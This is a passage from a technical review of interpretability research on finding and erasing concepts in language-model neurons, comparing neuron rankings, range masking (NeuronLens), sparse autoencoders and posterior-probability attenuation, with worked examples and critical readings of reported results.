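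The baseline's neurons were active regardless of the content, with an average activation of 2.47 on texts that state the fact and 2.24 on random texts. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital city and a birthplace, shared on average almost two of their roughly four baseline neurons, but only 0.09 neurons when attribution was used to choose them.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the approach to a model that also processes images, and measures how well an intervention suppresses the target and how well it preserves other knowledge. An earlier method did best at preserving other knowledge but suppressed the target less. Intervening on neurons that do very little will always preserve other knowledge, so neither measure is very informative alone.

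A parallel series of studies examines "expert units", which *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) defines as neurons whose response predicts whether a concept is present in the input. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) looked for them in pretrained transformers. To add a concept, the 2021 study fixed a small number of expert units at the values they typically have when the concept is present, and the model then generated text about it.

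*Whispering Experts* (2024) uses expert units to reduce toxic language. Its method, AurA, rates each neuron by AUROC, the probability that a random toxic text activates the neuron more than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AurA multiplies the activation of every neuron above 0.5 by

α = 2(1 − AUROC)

For "noun" in the made-up model, neuron 1 has an AUROC of 0.5 and keeps its activation. Neuron 2 has an AUROC of 1, so α = 0 and AurA silences it. Neuron 3 has an AUROC of 0.78, so its activation shrinks to 0.44 of its value. Users don't have to choose how many neurons to change or by how much, and they can build the factors directly into the model's weights. But AurA doesn't change neurons with an AUROC below 0.5, so for "verb" it would ignore neuron 2, which identifies verbs perfectly by being negative.

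Dampening a neuron doesn't remove its information. Multiplying all of neuron 3's activations by 0.44 keeps them in the same order, and a probe can compensate with a larger weight. Dampening does reduce the neuron's influence on later layers, which may be all a developer needs.

Even permanent changes to a model's weights may leave the knowledge recoverable. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erase concepts such as Harry Potter in this way. They test the edited model with questions about the target and about similar topics, then train it briefly on a few paragraphs about the target and test it again. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on four-option questions rose back to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods. It reached only 35% when the vectors for individual tokens were edited as well as the feed-forward blocks, compared with 25% for guessing. Studies that mask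 neurons while the model runs don't usually include a retraining test, and their results are evidence about the neurons rather than about lasting removal.

### Ranking by activation alone

Haider and colleagues built their erasure test largely from existing parts. They sorted activations by concept in the usual way, and took the ranking by probe weights from Dalvi and colleagues and Probeless from Antverg and Belinkov. They also set the selected neurons to zero, as Dai and colleagues had done. Their third ranking, max-activation, scores neuron j for concept c by its mean absolute activation:

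score(j, c) = mean of |activation of j| over all vectors in H_c

They use the absolute value because strongly negative activations can matter as much as positive ones. For nouns in the made-up model:

| | Activations on nouns | Max-activation score | Probeless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

Max-activation ranks the neurons 1, 3, 2, the reverse of Probeless. Neuron 1 comes first even though its mean is the same on nouns and verbs, because the score for a concept doesn't depend on activations for any other concept.

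Haider and colleagues credit this score to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which is an odd source. That paper's stated contributions are about pruning, which means removing parts of a network to leave a smaller one that trains just as well. They don't include a way to rank neurons by their activation on a concept. The baseline in Dai and colleagues' study is a much closer precedent, and it performed badly there.

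### Three rankings under the same test

For the comparison, Haider and colleagues used short texts labelled with one of six emotions. GPT-2 had been fine-tuned for this task, while the newer and larger Llama 3.2 3B worked from a few examples in its prompt. For each emotion in turn, they zeroed the top 30% of neurons near the end of the model. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

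| | GPT-2, target | GPT-2, auxiliary | Llama, target | Llama, auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | −52.4 | −8.6 | −75.1 | −75.1 |
| Probe weights | −5.2 | −1.8 | −17.7 | −16.9 |
| Max-activation | −73.5 | −10.3 | −80.5 | −51.1 |

Max-activation suppressed the target most in both models, and Haider and colleagues adopted it for their main experiments. On Fereidouni and colleagues' metric, it scored 63.2 points in GPT-2, compared with 43.8 for Probeless and 3.4 for the probe. In Llama, max-activation scored 29.4, Probeless 0 and the probe 0.8. None of the three came close to clean erasure in Llama, where even max-activation cut the model's accuracy on the other emotions by more than half.

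Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper's main results repeat the max-activation accuracies for GPT-2 but give the share of masked neurons as 50%, so the three rankings may not have been tested with the same share masked. For Llama, the main results also use 30% of neurons but report drops of 79.5 and 69.6 points, which would cut max-activation's score from 29.4 to 9.9.

### Why the rankings did so differently

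Probeless is at a disadvantage in this test because it produces a single ranking for emotion in general. Antverg and Belinkov's formula, which Haider and colleagues reproduce, adds up the differences between all pairs of labels. Six emotions form 15 pairs, and only five involve joy. A researcher who follows the ranking will therefore mask the same neurons whether the target is joy or fear. Each emotion then loses the same accuracy as a target and as an auxiliary concept, so the two averages should be nearly equal.

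The two drops are equal in Llama, at 75.1 points, but in GPT-2 they are 52.4 and 8.6 points, too far apart to come from one shared mask. The pseudocode for the full method passes the ranking function the target's activations and those of all other concepts. Haider and colleagues may therefore have compared each emotion with the rest, at least for GPT-2. If so, the formula can't explain the poor result in Llama.

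The probe has a different problem because it gives large weights to neurons that distinguish emotions, even if their activations are tiny. Setting such a neuron to zero hardly changes the vector, so it has little effect on the rest of the model. The probe's small auxiliary losses don't show that it selects neurons precisely, since zeroing those neurons barely affected the target either.

Max-activation has the opposite bias. Zeroing a neuron changes the vector by the size of its activation, so the top-ranked neurons are those whose removal changes the target's vectors most. The noun mean in the made-up model, (5.0, 1.0, 2.0), has a squared length of 25 + 1 + 4 = 30, and zeroing neuron 1 removes 25 of that. This would probably change the output a lot even if neuron 1 had nothing to do with nouns. Antverg and Belinkov's own test had a similar bias towards Probeless. A fairer comparison would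 mask sets of neurons that change the vector by equal amounts.

A smaller experiment on pronouns supports this reading. Haider and colleagues collected 500 examples per concept from Wikipedia text, ranked Llama's neurons on 400 of them and tested on the rest, masking the top 20%:

| | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-activation | −79 points | −35 points | 8.94 |
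| Probeless | −73 points | −24 points | 2.03 |

Probeless suppressed the target almost as well, harmed the other pronouns less, and scored higher on the difference between the two effects, 49 points against 44. The intact model's perplexity was about 7, so masking by max-activation more than doubled it. Many of the masked neurons were evidently needed for text of all kinds. Haider and colleagues switched to Probeless for their experiments on pronouns, punctuation, brackets and verb agreement.

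### The return of zeroing

Haider and colleagues cite Antverg and Belinkov as a precedent for zeroing, although Antverg and Belinkov found zeroing ineffective and preferred to shift activations. The ranking method is unlikely to explain the different results, because zeroing the top neurons from Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, lowered target accuracy by more than 50 points in both GPT-2 and Llama. The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. Multilingual BERT only had to reproduce a word in its input, and many neurons carry information about which word that is. A model that has to choose one of six emotions from a single vector near its output has fewer ways to compensate for zeroed neurons.

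Zeroing works in this setting, but it is crude. Haider and colleagues compared it with two gentler interventions on Llama, masking 30% of the neurons for each of DBPedia's 14 categories of encyclopedia article. Zeroing reduced accuracy by about 99 points on the target category and 91 on the others. One of the gentler interventions, dampening, multiplies each activation by a fixed fraction. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another.) It reduced accuracy by 71 and 32 points on average. Dampening was much more selective, but it reduced target accuracy by less than 40 points for four of the categories.

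The other alternative was to replace each activation with the neuron's average over Wikipedia text. This reduced target accuracy by 94 points and auxiliary accuracy by 63, so it was also more selective than zeroing. But it did more damage to the model's general language ability, raising perplexity by between 7.4 and 8.8, compared with 5.2 for zeroing and between 2.9 and 3.7 for dampening. On news stories, perplexity rose by more than 20 with mean replacement and by 5.8 with zeroing. Morcos and colleagues had also found mean replacement more damaging than zeroing in image classifiers, while Li and Janson found the reverse for whole components of GPT-2.

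All three interventions treat a neuron the same way on every input, whether or not the target concept is present. Haider and colleagues proposed still zeroing the neuron, but only when its activation falls in the range typical of the target concept.

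## Erasing activation ranges instead of whole neurons

Haider and colleagues' range-based method, NeuronLens, targets polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The method first appeared in 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features of varying importance in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,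 it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

The pentagon shows how a neuron becomes polysemantic. Suppose the first feature points along the horizontal axis, and call that axis a neuron. The neuron's value is 1 when only the first feature is present, 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) for either of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for either of the remaining two. It responds to all five features, but at different levels, which is a reason to look at ranges of activation. Ranges can't separate the two neighbours, though, because both give the same value. And if the first feature occurs together with one of the remaining two, the value is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, close to the value for a neighbour.

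Elhage and colleagues call this mixing interference. A network can tolerate it when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. Large networks also have room for more features than the pentagon suggests. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition and polysemanticity are related but distinct. A network with two features and two neurons does not need superposition, but if the features lie diagonally between the axes, both neurons will respond to both features. This matters for NeuronLens because it works on hidden-state neurons. Elhage and colleagues list the transformer's hidden state among the representations whose axes have no special status, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes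 that do. Rotation tests by de Varda and colleagues found only a slight preference for the model's own axes.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the corpus

A neuron can also seem to have one clear meaning because of the text a researcher happens to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels through BERT. They took one vector per sentence from the last layer and read the ten sentences that most activated a neuron.

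On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded to questions about what a song meant. On one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have found a convincing explanation of the neuron, but the explanation would have depended on the source.

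To see how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets drawn at random. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources. But the annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, so finding one is no evidence that a neuron is special.

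Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators reported far more of them than others.

Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across sources. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% in all four sources. Chance alone would produce about 1.7% in one source and almost none in all four, so a few neurons do track patterns that aren't specific to one source.

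The activation levels changed between sources as well. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two sources, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. A range that fits sports stories in one newspaper archive may therefore not fit sports stories elsewhere. Haider and colleagues measured and tested each range on the same dataset, so their results don't show whether the ranges hold on other datasets.

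There is still good reason to look beyond the top activations. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activation range accounts for very little of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

### Salient neurons that several classes share

Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the most salient for more than one concept. For each class, they took the top 30% of GPT-2's neurons, about 230 of 768, ranked by max-activation. On IMDB film reviews, the lists for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random lists of this size would share about 30% of their neurons.

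This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity. A neuron that is always strongly active appears on every list that max-activation produces. Neuron 1 in the made-up model would therefore count as polysemantic for nouns and verbs, although it may respond to neither. Positive and negative sentiment are also related concepts, since a neuron that detects opinions of any kind would be useful for both.

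### How range masking works

For each selected neuron, NeuronLens computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on the target concept. The range is

from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

When the model runs, an activation inside this range becomes zero and an activation outside it stays the same. The noun ranges in the made-up model are:

| | Noun mean | Standard deviation | Noun range | Activations on verbs | Verbs in range |
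|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 5.0 | 0.16 | 4.59 to 5.41 | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 | All |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.59 to 1.41 | −1.0, −1.2, −0.8 | None |
| Neuron 3 | 2.0 | 0.82 | −0.04 to 4.04 | 1, 0, 2 | All |

Range masking preserves the verbs for neuron 2, but it is no better than whole-neuron masking for the other two neurons. Neuron 2 also ranks last by max-activation.

If activations follow a bell curve, 98.8% of them fall within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. Range masking should therefore suppress the target concept almost exactly as much as whole-neuron masking does, and any advantage must come from leaving some activations for other concepts unchanged.

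The range must be wide enough to erase the target concept but narrow enough to preserve the others. On AG-News, Haider and colleagues widened GPT-2's ranges from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations, which lowered accuracy on the target from 90% to 61% but on the auxiliary concepts only from 94.5% to 93.1%. Widening them further to 4.5 hardly changed target accuracy but reduced auxiliary accuracy to 88%.

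### What range masking spared

For the main comparison, Haider and colleagues masked the top 50% of neurons in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Target, whole neurons | Target, ranges | Auxiliary, whole neurons | Auxiliary, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
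| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Range masking did less damage to the auxiliary concepts in all six cases, with practically the same effect on the target. Erasure was close to clean in GPT-2 on DBPedia but far from clean in Llama. Haider and colleagues kept only DBPedia texts that Llama had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Whole-neuron masking reduced its accuracy on the auxiliary categories to 9%, near the 7% expected from guessing among 14 categories, and range masking reduced it to 34%.

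Neither method affected BERT much. On DBPedia, masking half of the neurons lowered target accuracy by less than 3 points and didn't lower auxiliary accuracy. For Llama on IMDB, masking ranges instead of whole neurons made little difference. Auxiliary accuracy fell by an average of 38 points with ranges and 39 with whole neurons.

The benefit for general language ability was clearer. With the AG-News masks, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 for whole neurons but only to 8.0 for ranges, and the other two datasets gave similar results. Haider and colleagues report that range masking preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while whole-neuron masking lowered them by up to 2.3 points. These differences are too small to mean much. The detailed results all change in steps of half a point, which would fit a test of only 200 questions, where 2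 points would be four questions.

Accuracy and confidence didn't always agree. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For GPT-2 on AG-News, average auxiliary confidence fell by 16.3 points with whole-neuron masking and by 22.3 with range masking. The average hides a split between the four targets:

| Erased concept | Auxiliary confidence, whole neurons | Auxiliary confidence, ranges |
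|---|---|---|
| World | −22.4 | −0.8 |
| Sports | −25.7 | −6.9 |
| Business | −13.2 | −30.6 |
| Science and technology | −3.7 | −51.0 |

When the target was science and technology, range masking also reduced accuracy on the other classes by 8.0 points, compared with 2.4 for masking whole neurons. Zeroing fewer activations can therefore do more harm, possibly because a partly masked vector is less similar to what the model normally processes than a vector with the same neurons zeroed every time.

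### Erasing single words

The tests on pronouns, punctuation, brackets and verb forms are closer to the linguistic properties that the earlier neuron studies examined. Haider and colleagues gave Llama the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it predicted the right next word or symbol.

For pronouns, the average auxiliary loss fell from 24 points with whole neurons to 6 with ranges. For the verb forms "do", "does", "has" and "have", it fell from 27 points to 2, while the target loss rose from 66 to 70. These are the method's best results on Llama, though each concept had only 100 test examples.

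It is less clear that the verb experiment erased anything grammatical. If the masked neurons for "does" encoded singular number, masking them should also harm "has". Range masking for "does" instead raised average accuracy on the auxiliary verb forms by 15 points. The neurons probably help produce a particular word, unlike Lakretz and colleagues' number neurons, which store whether the subject is singular or plural.

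### Testing the claim of limited overlap

NeuronLens depends on a neuron's activations having distinct distributions for different concepts. Haider and colleagues describe these distributions as bell-shaped with limited overlap, and they measured both properties.

The evidence that activations follow a bell curve is reasonably good. For each neuron and concept, the researchers compared the cumulative distribution of the activations with that of a normal distribution. In Llama, the two stayed within 10 percentage points of each other at every value for between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset. Average kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so extreme values were somewhat more common than the bell curve predicts.

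A bell shape doesn't imply separation, however, since two bell curves can lie on top of each other. Haider and colleagues compared every pair of concepts within a dataset and grouped the results by the amount of overlap:

| | Under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia | 86% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| BERT, Emotions | 56% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 67% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
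| GPT-2, Emotions | 22% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Llama, DBPedia | 27% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| Llama, AG-News | 18% | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 20% | 34% | 42% |

"Limited overlap" is a fair description of BERT on DBPedia, but not of Llama on Emotions, where 76% of the comparisons overlapped by more than half. In plots of individual neurons, the most salient ones had more distinct distributions than the rest, so the overlap among masked neurons may be smaller than in the table. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions partly overlap and that NeuronLens can't fully separate the concepts.

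Moderate separation between concepts helps little when the ranges are this wide. Suppose the activations for a target and an auxiliary concept are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If their means are one standard deviation apart, the target's range contains 93% of the auxiliary concept's activations. At two standard deviations it contains 69%, and at three, 31%. A neuron must therefore separate two concepts very well before range masking leaves most of the auxiliary concept's activations unchanged. This is consistent with the large auxiliary losses in Llama.

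Haider and colleagues also read texts from different parts of a neuron's range. Near the mean of its science-and-technology range, Llama's neuron 1525 responded to stories about computer chips. Near the upper end, the stories also involved business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet. These examples are weak evidence that meaning changes steadily with activation, because the language model that picked out the themes and keywords, Gemini Pro, had been given the class labels and each text's position in the range. One story about an IBM supercomputer breaking a speed record also appears under "World / Sports", although it is plainly about technology.

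NeuronLens can only find ranges for concepts that someone has labelled. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several language-model agents to break down what activates a neuron, group the pieces by meaning and revise each description against the neuron's activations. Its descriptions matched the activations significantly better than those from methods that describe a neuron in one pass.

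### Many neurons, one layer and a fixed set of answers

The share of masked neurons is large. Half of a GPT-2 layer is 384 neurons, and 30% of a Llama 3.2 3B layer is over 900, whereas Dai and colleagues changed about four feed-forward neurons per fact. The NeuronLens results therefore don't show that a concept is located in only a few neurons.

They also make the advantage of range masking look larger than it would be in a lighter intervention. When Haider and colleagues masked 20% of GPT-2's last layer on Emotions, the average auxiliary loss was 6.0 points with whole neurons and 4.5 with ranges. That gap of 1.5 points grew to 5.9 when they masked 50%. Above 50%, accuracy collapsed with whole-neuron masking but fell gradually with range masking.

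Nearly all the results come from one place near the end of the model. Haider and colleagues chose it after testing each of GPT-2's 12 layers, because it combined a large effect on the target with small side effects. It suits the method because, in their plots, the classes overlap heavily in early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6. The result was different even at layer 10, where range masking lowered auxiliary accuracy by 23 points on average, compared with 14 for whole neurons, although it also suppressed the target more (53 points against 43).

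This late in the model, little computation remains before it predicts a label. Zeroing a neuron mostly removes one term from the sum that determines each label's score, much like zeroing an input to a linear probe. The model may still represent sport in its earlier layers and use that information for other purposes. GPT-2 had also learned the labels as special tokens during fine-tuning, so the masked neurons may matter for producing the token "sports" rather than for recognizing a sports story.

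Range masking also has a built-in advantage, because it zeroes about 99% of the selected activations on target texts but only those that fall in range on other texts. It will therefore tend to harm performance on the target more, even if the selected neurons have no special role in representing it. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen neurons would show how much the ranking contributes.

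### Alternatives to zeroing

Haider and colleagues also combined the ranges with the two gentler interventions they had tried on whole neurons, dampening and mean replacement. They added a third, adaptive dampening, which multiplies an activation x inside the range by

0.5 · |x − μ| / 2.5σ

An activation at the target's mean becomes zero, and one at the edge of the range loses half its value. In the made-up model, a noun with an activation of 3 on neuron 3 would keep about a quarter of it. For Llama on DBPedia, with 30% of neurons selected, the average losses and the increases in perplexity were:

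| | Target loss, whole / ranges | Auxiliary loss, whole / ranges | Added perplexity, whole / ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 99 / 99 points | 91 / 66 points | 5.2 / 0.9 |
| Dampening | 71 / 70 points | 32 / 23 points | 2.9–3.7 / 0.5–0.8 |
| Mean replacement | 94 / 94 points | 63 / 41 points | 7.4–8.8 / 0.4–0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | ranges only: 69 points | ranges only: 19 points | ranges only: 0.4–0.6 |

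Using ranges helped with every intervention, but the choice of intervention mattered at least as much. Dampening whole neurons harmed the auxiliary categories only half as much as zeroing ranges did. Haider and colleagues consider adaptive dampening the best balance overall. It had the smallest side effects, but it suppressed the target much less than mean replacement within ranges did. Mean replacement had a slightly larger gap between target and auxiliary losses, at 53 points to 50.

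The comparison with steering was less favourable to range masking. On AG-News, Haider and colleagues steered Llama by subtracting a multiple of the difference-in-means vector from its activations at layer 14. When they erased sports, steering lowered accuracy by 98 points on that class and by 1 point on the other classes. Range masking at the same layer, with narrower ranges, lowered accuracy by 98 and 34 points respectively. When they erased "world", however, steering barely changed accuracy on that class, while range masking lowered it by 95 points. Range masking also raised perplexity less than steering did for all four classes.

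### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of dividing a polysemantic neuron into ranges, researchers can look for a new set of units that each respond to one concept. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's activations. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, it converts a hidden state h into a much longer vector z, then reconstructs h from it:

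z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The function f is an activation function, and the language model stays fixed throughout. A common version of the training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |z_k|

The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate. The second is an L1 penalty like the one in Linguistic Correlation Analysis, but it applies to activations instead of weights, so that only a few units are active on any input. Training requires no labels. If superposition packs many rare features into a few dimensions, a longer vector that is mostly zeros may give each feature its own unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the units were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

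Fereidouni and colleagues, including three of the NeuronLens researchers, tested whether these units separate labelled concepts better than hidden-state neurons do. Their study, published at a conference in March 2026, used Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with five datasets that included part-of-speech tags, named entities and document classes.

They first listed the 80 most active neurons for each concept and measured how many appeared on every list. For four parts of speech in Gemma, the overlap was about 38% among hidden-state neurons, 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 units, and lower still in one with 65,000.

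Counting shared neurons ignores whether their activations differ between concepts, so the researchers also defined a separability score. For k concepts, let f_i be the distribution of a neuron's activations on concept i, M the average of these distributions, and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Then

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_i)

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. If all concepts are equally common, the ratio under the square root is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the neuron's activation removes, so it is closely related to the normalized mutual information that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used. Because of the square root, a score of 0.34 corresponds to removing only about 12% of the uncertainty.

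The average scores were:

| | Part of speech | Named entities | AG-News | Emotions | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, hidden state | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, 16,000 units | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, 65,000 units | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek, hidden state | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, autoencoder | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

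The autoencoders scored higher in every case, but one scoring rule favours them. A unit gets a score of 1 if all its activations come from a single concept. A unit that responds to one sports story in a thousand and to nothing else would count as perfectly separable, although it misses the other 999. Hidden-state neurons are active on every input, so they can't get a score of 1 this way.

### Suppression by posterior probability

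Range masking treats every activation in the range alike, even if it is more typical of another concept. Fereidouni and colleagues' own intervention, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), takes the other concepts into account. It applies Bayes' rule to one neuron at a time, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

p(c | x) = f_c(x) / Σ f_m(x)

x′ = [1 − p(c | x)] · x

The sum runs over all concepts m, and the formula applies only to activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean. The more clearly an activation indicates the target, the more APP reduces it.

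The made-up model shows the difference, using bell curves for the distributions, whereas the actual method estimates them from histograms with 2,048 bins. For a noun with activations of 5.0, 1.0 and 3.0 on neurons 1, 2 and 3, range masking sets all three to zero. On neuron 1, the probability of "noun" at 5.0 is only 1/3, because verbs cluster more tightly around that value, so APP reduces the activation to 3.3. On neuron 2, the probability is almost 1, so the activation becomes zero. On neuron 3, the probability is 0.90, which leaves an activation of 0.3. Unlike AurA, APP would also silence neuron 2 when the target is verbs.

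The table gives the accuracy lost on the target and, after the slash, on the auxiliary concepts, in percentage points. The results are for Gemma, with and without a 65,000-unit autoencoder in which about 93 units are active at a time:

| | Hidden state, APP | Hidden state, full masking | Autoencoder, APP | Autoencoder, full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 28 / 5 | 71 / 59 | 58 / 28 | 68 / 68 |
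| Named entities | 9 / 1 | 26 / 13 | 54 / 3 | 55 / 17 |
| AG-News | 36 / 1 | 28 / 19 | 62 / 2 | 67 / 7 |
| Emotions | 7 / 2 | 13 / 9 | 27 / 4 | 42 / 30 |
| DBPedia | 13 / 1 | 36 / 19 | 41 / 1 | 41 / 14 |

On hidden-state neurons, APP had small side effects, but it also removed less of the target than full masking did, except on AG-News. Combining APP with an autoencoder worked much better. For named entities and DBPedia, the combination suppressed the target as much as full masking did, with auxiliary losses of only 3 points and 1 point respectively. Part of speech remained difficult, with a loss of 28 points on the other tags.

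APP also raised Gemma's perplexity less than any other method in all 25 comparisons. On hidden-state neurons the increase was 0.1 to 0.6, compared with 0.4 to 2.3 for range masking and adaptive dampening, and 11 to 24 for full masking. AurA, which also uses information about the other concepts, was about as good as APP at selective erasure and often better on the autoencoders.

In DeepSeek, the more selective erasure with the autoencoder also harmed the model's general language ability. APP raised perplexity by at most 0.3 on hidden-state neurons, but by 1.3 to 7.1 on autoencoder units. For part of speech, AurA raised it by 2.5 on the same units, compared with 7.1 for APP.

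Fereidouni and colleagues argue that separability predicts how selective an intervention can be. Across models and datasets, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with the average selectivity of the four partial methods and at 0.66 with that of full masking. But autoencoders score higher than hidden states on both separability and selectivity, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. A correlation within each group would be more informative.

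The study shares several limits with NeuronLens. The researchers intervened just before the output layer and only at the token where the model gives its answer. The published numbers come from single runs, though the researchers report that repeating some of them gave identical results. Full masking and range masking changed only the top 10% to 40% of neurons, while APP and AurA could change any neuron in the layer.

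Autoencoder units can be polysemantic too. Haider and colleagues tested range masking on an average of 59 units per DBPedia category, out of 65,000. Range masking reduced the auxiliary loss from 17.5 points to 9.8 and the increase in perplexity from 6.2 to 0.3, compared with masking the units completely. *OrthoEraser* (2026) instead addresses the remaining entanglement by zeroing the units for an unwanted concept, observing which other units change, and then adjusting the intervention to protect them.

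All these comparisons are between autoencoders and hidden-state neurons. The result may not hold for feed-forward neurons, which Arora and colleagues found to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder units.

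## Feed-forward neurons in large language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have increasingly looked for concepts in feed-forward neurons instead of hidden-state neurons, mainly because the activation function acts on each feed-forward neuron separately. Rotating the vector space of these neurons would therefore change what the feed-forward block computes.

Rotating the values of feed-forward neurons before the activation function can change the result. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, −2) and the function sets negative numbers to zero, which gives (3, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first turns them into about (3.5, 0.7). Both are positive, so the function leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −2) instead of (3, 0). A hidden state, however, goes straight into the next layer's matrices, apart from some rescaling. These matrices could undo a rotation, so the model's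 output would stay the same.

Arora and colleagues found two differences in Llama 3.1 8B that fit this explanation. They estimated how much each neuron inside the feed-forward blocks, and each neuron at the blocks' output, contributes to the model's choice of verb form. The estimates inside the blocks were more extreme than those at the output, so fewer neurons made up the same total. The highest-scoring neurons inside the blocks also came from layers throughout the model, whereas those at the output came mostly from the last two layers.

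Llama and most other recent models use a gated version of the block. Leaving out constants, it computes

a = σ(W_gate h)

z = a · (W_up h), number by number

MLP(h) = W_down z

Each feed-forward neuron therefore has two values that could count as its activation, the gate value a and the product z. Only z feeds into the block's output. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

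### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched feed-forward neurons with sparse probes. A sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most k neurons:

minimize the prediction error, with at most k nonzero weights

This limit fixes the number of neurons in advance, unlike the L1 penalty in Linguistic Correlation Analysis. With k = 1, the probe's accuracy measures how well the best single neuron predicts a concept. If accuracy rises sharply at k = 2 or k = 5, the concept depends on a combination of neurons.

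Suppose neuron A responds to past-tense verbs and place names, and neuron B to past-tense verbs and numbers. Either neuron alone gives false alarms as a detector of past-tense verbs. A probe that uses both neurons (k = 2) can add their activations and require a total that only a past-tense verb reaches. Superposition would produce such combinations.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that small combinations of neurons in early layers represent many features in superposition, and that some single neurons in middle layers seem to be dedicated to higher-level features of the context. Like any probe, though, a sparse probe may find encoded information that the model does not use.

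### Acceptable and unacceptable sentences

Other recent studies use labelled contrasts without training a probe. Their labels often come from BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 phenomena of English grammar with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, such as "the boys greet" and "the boys greets".

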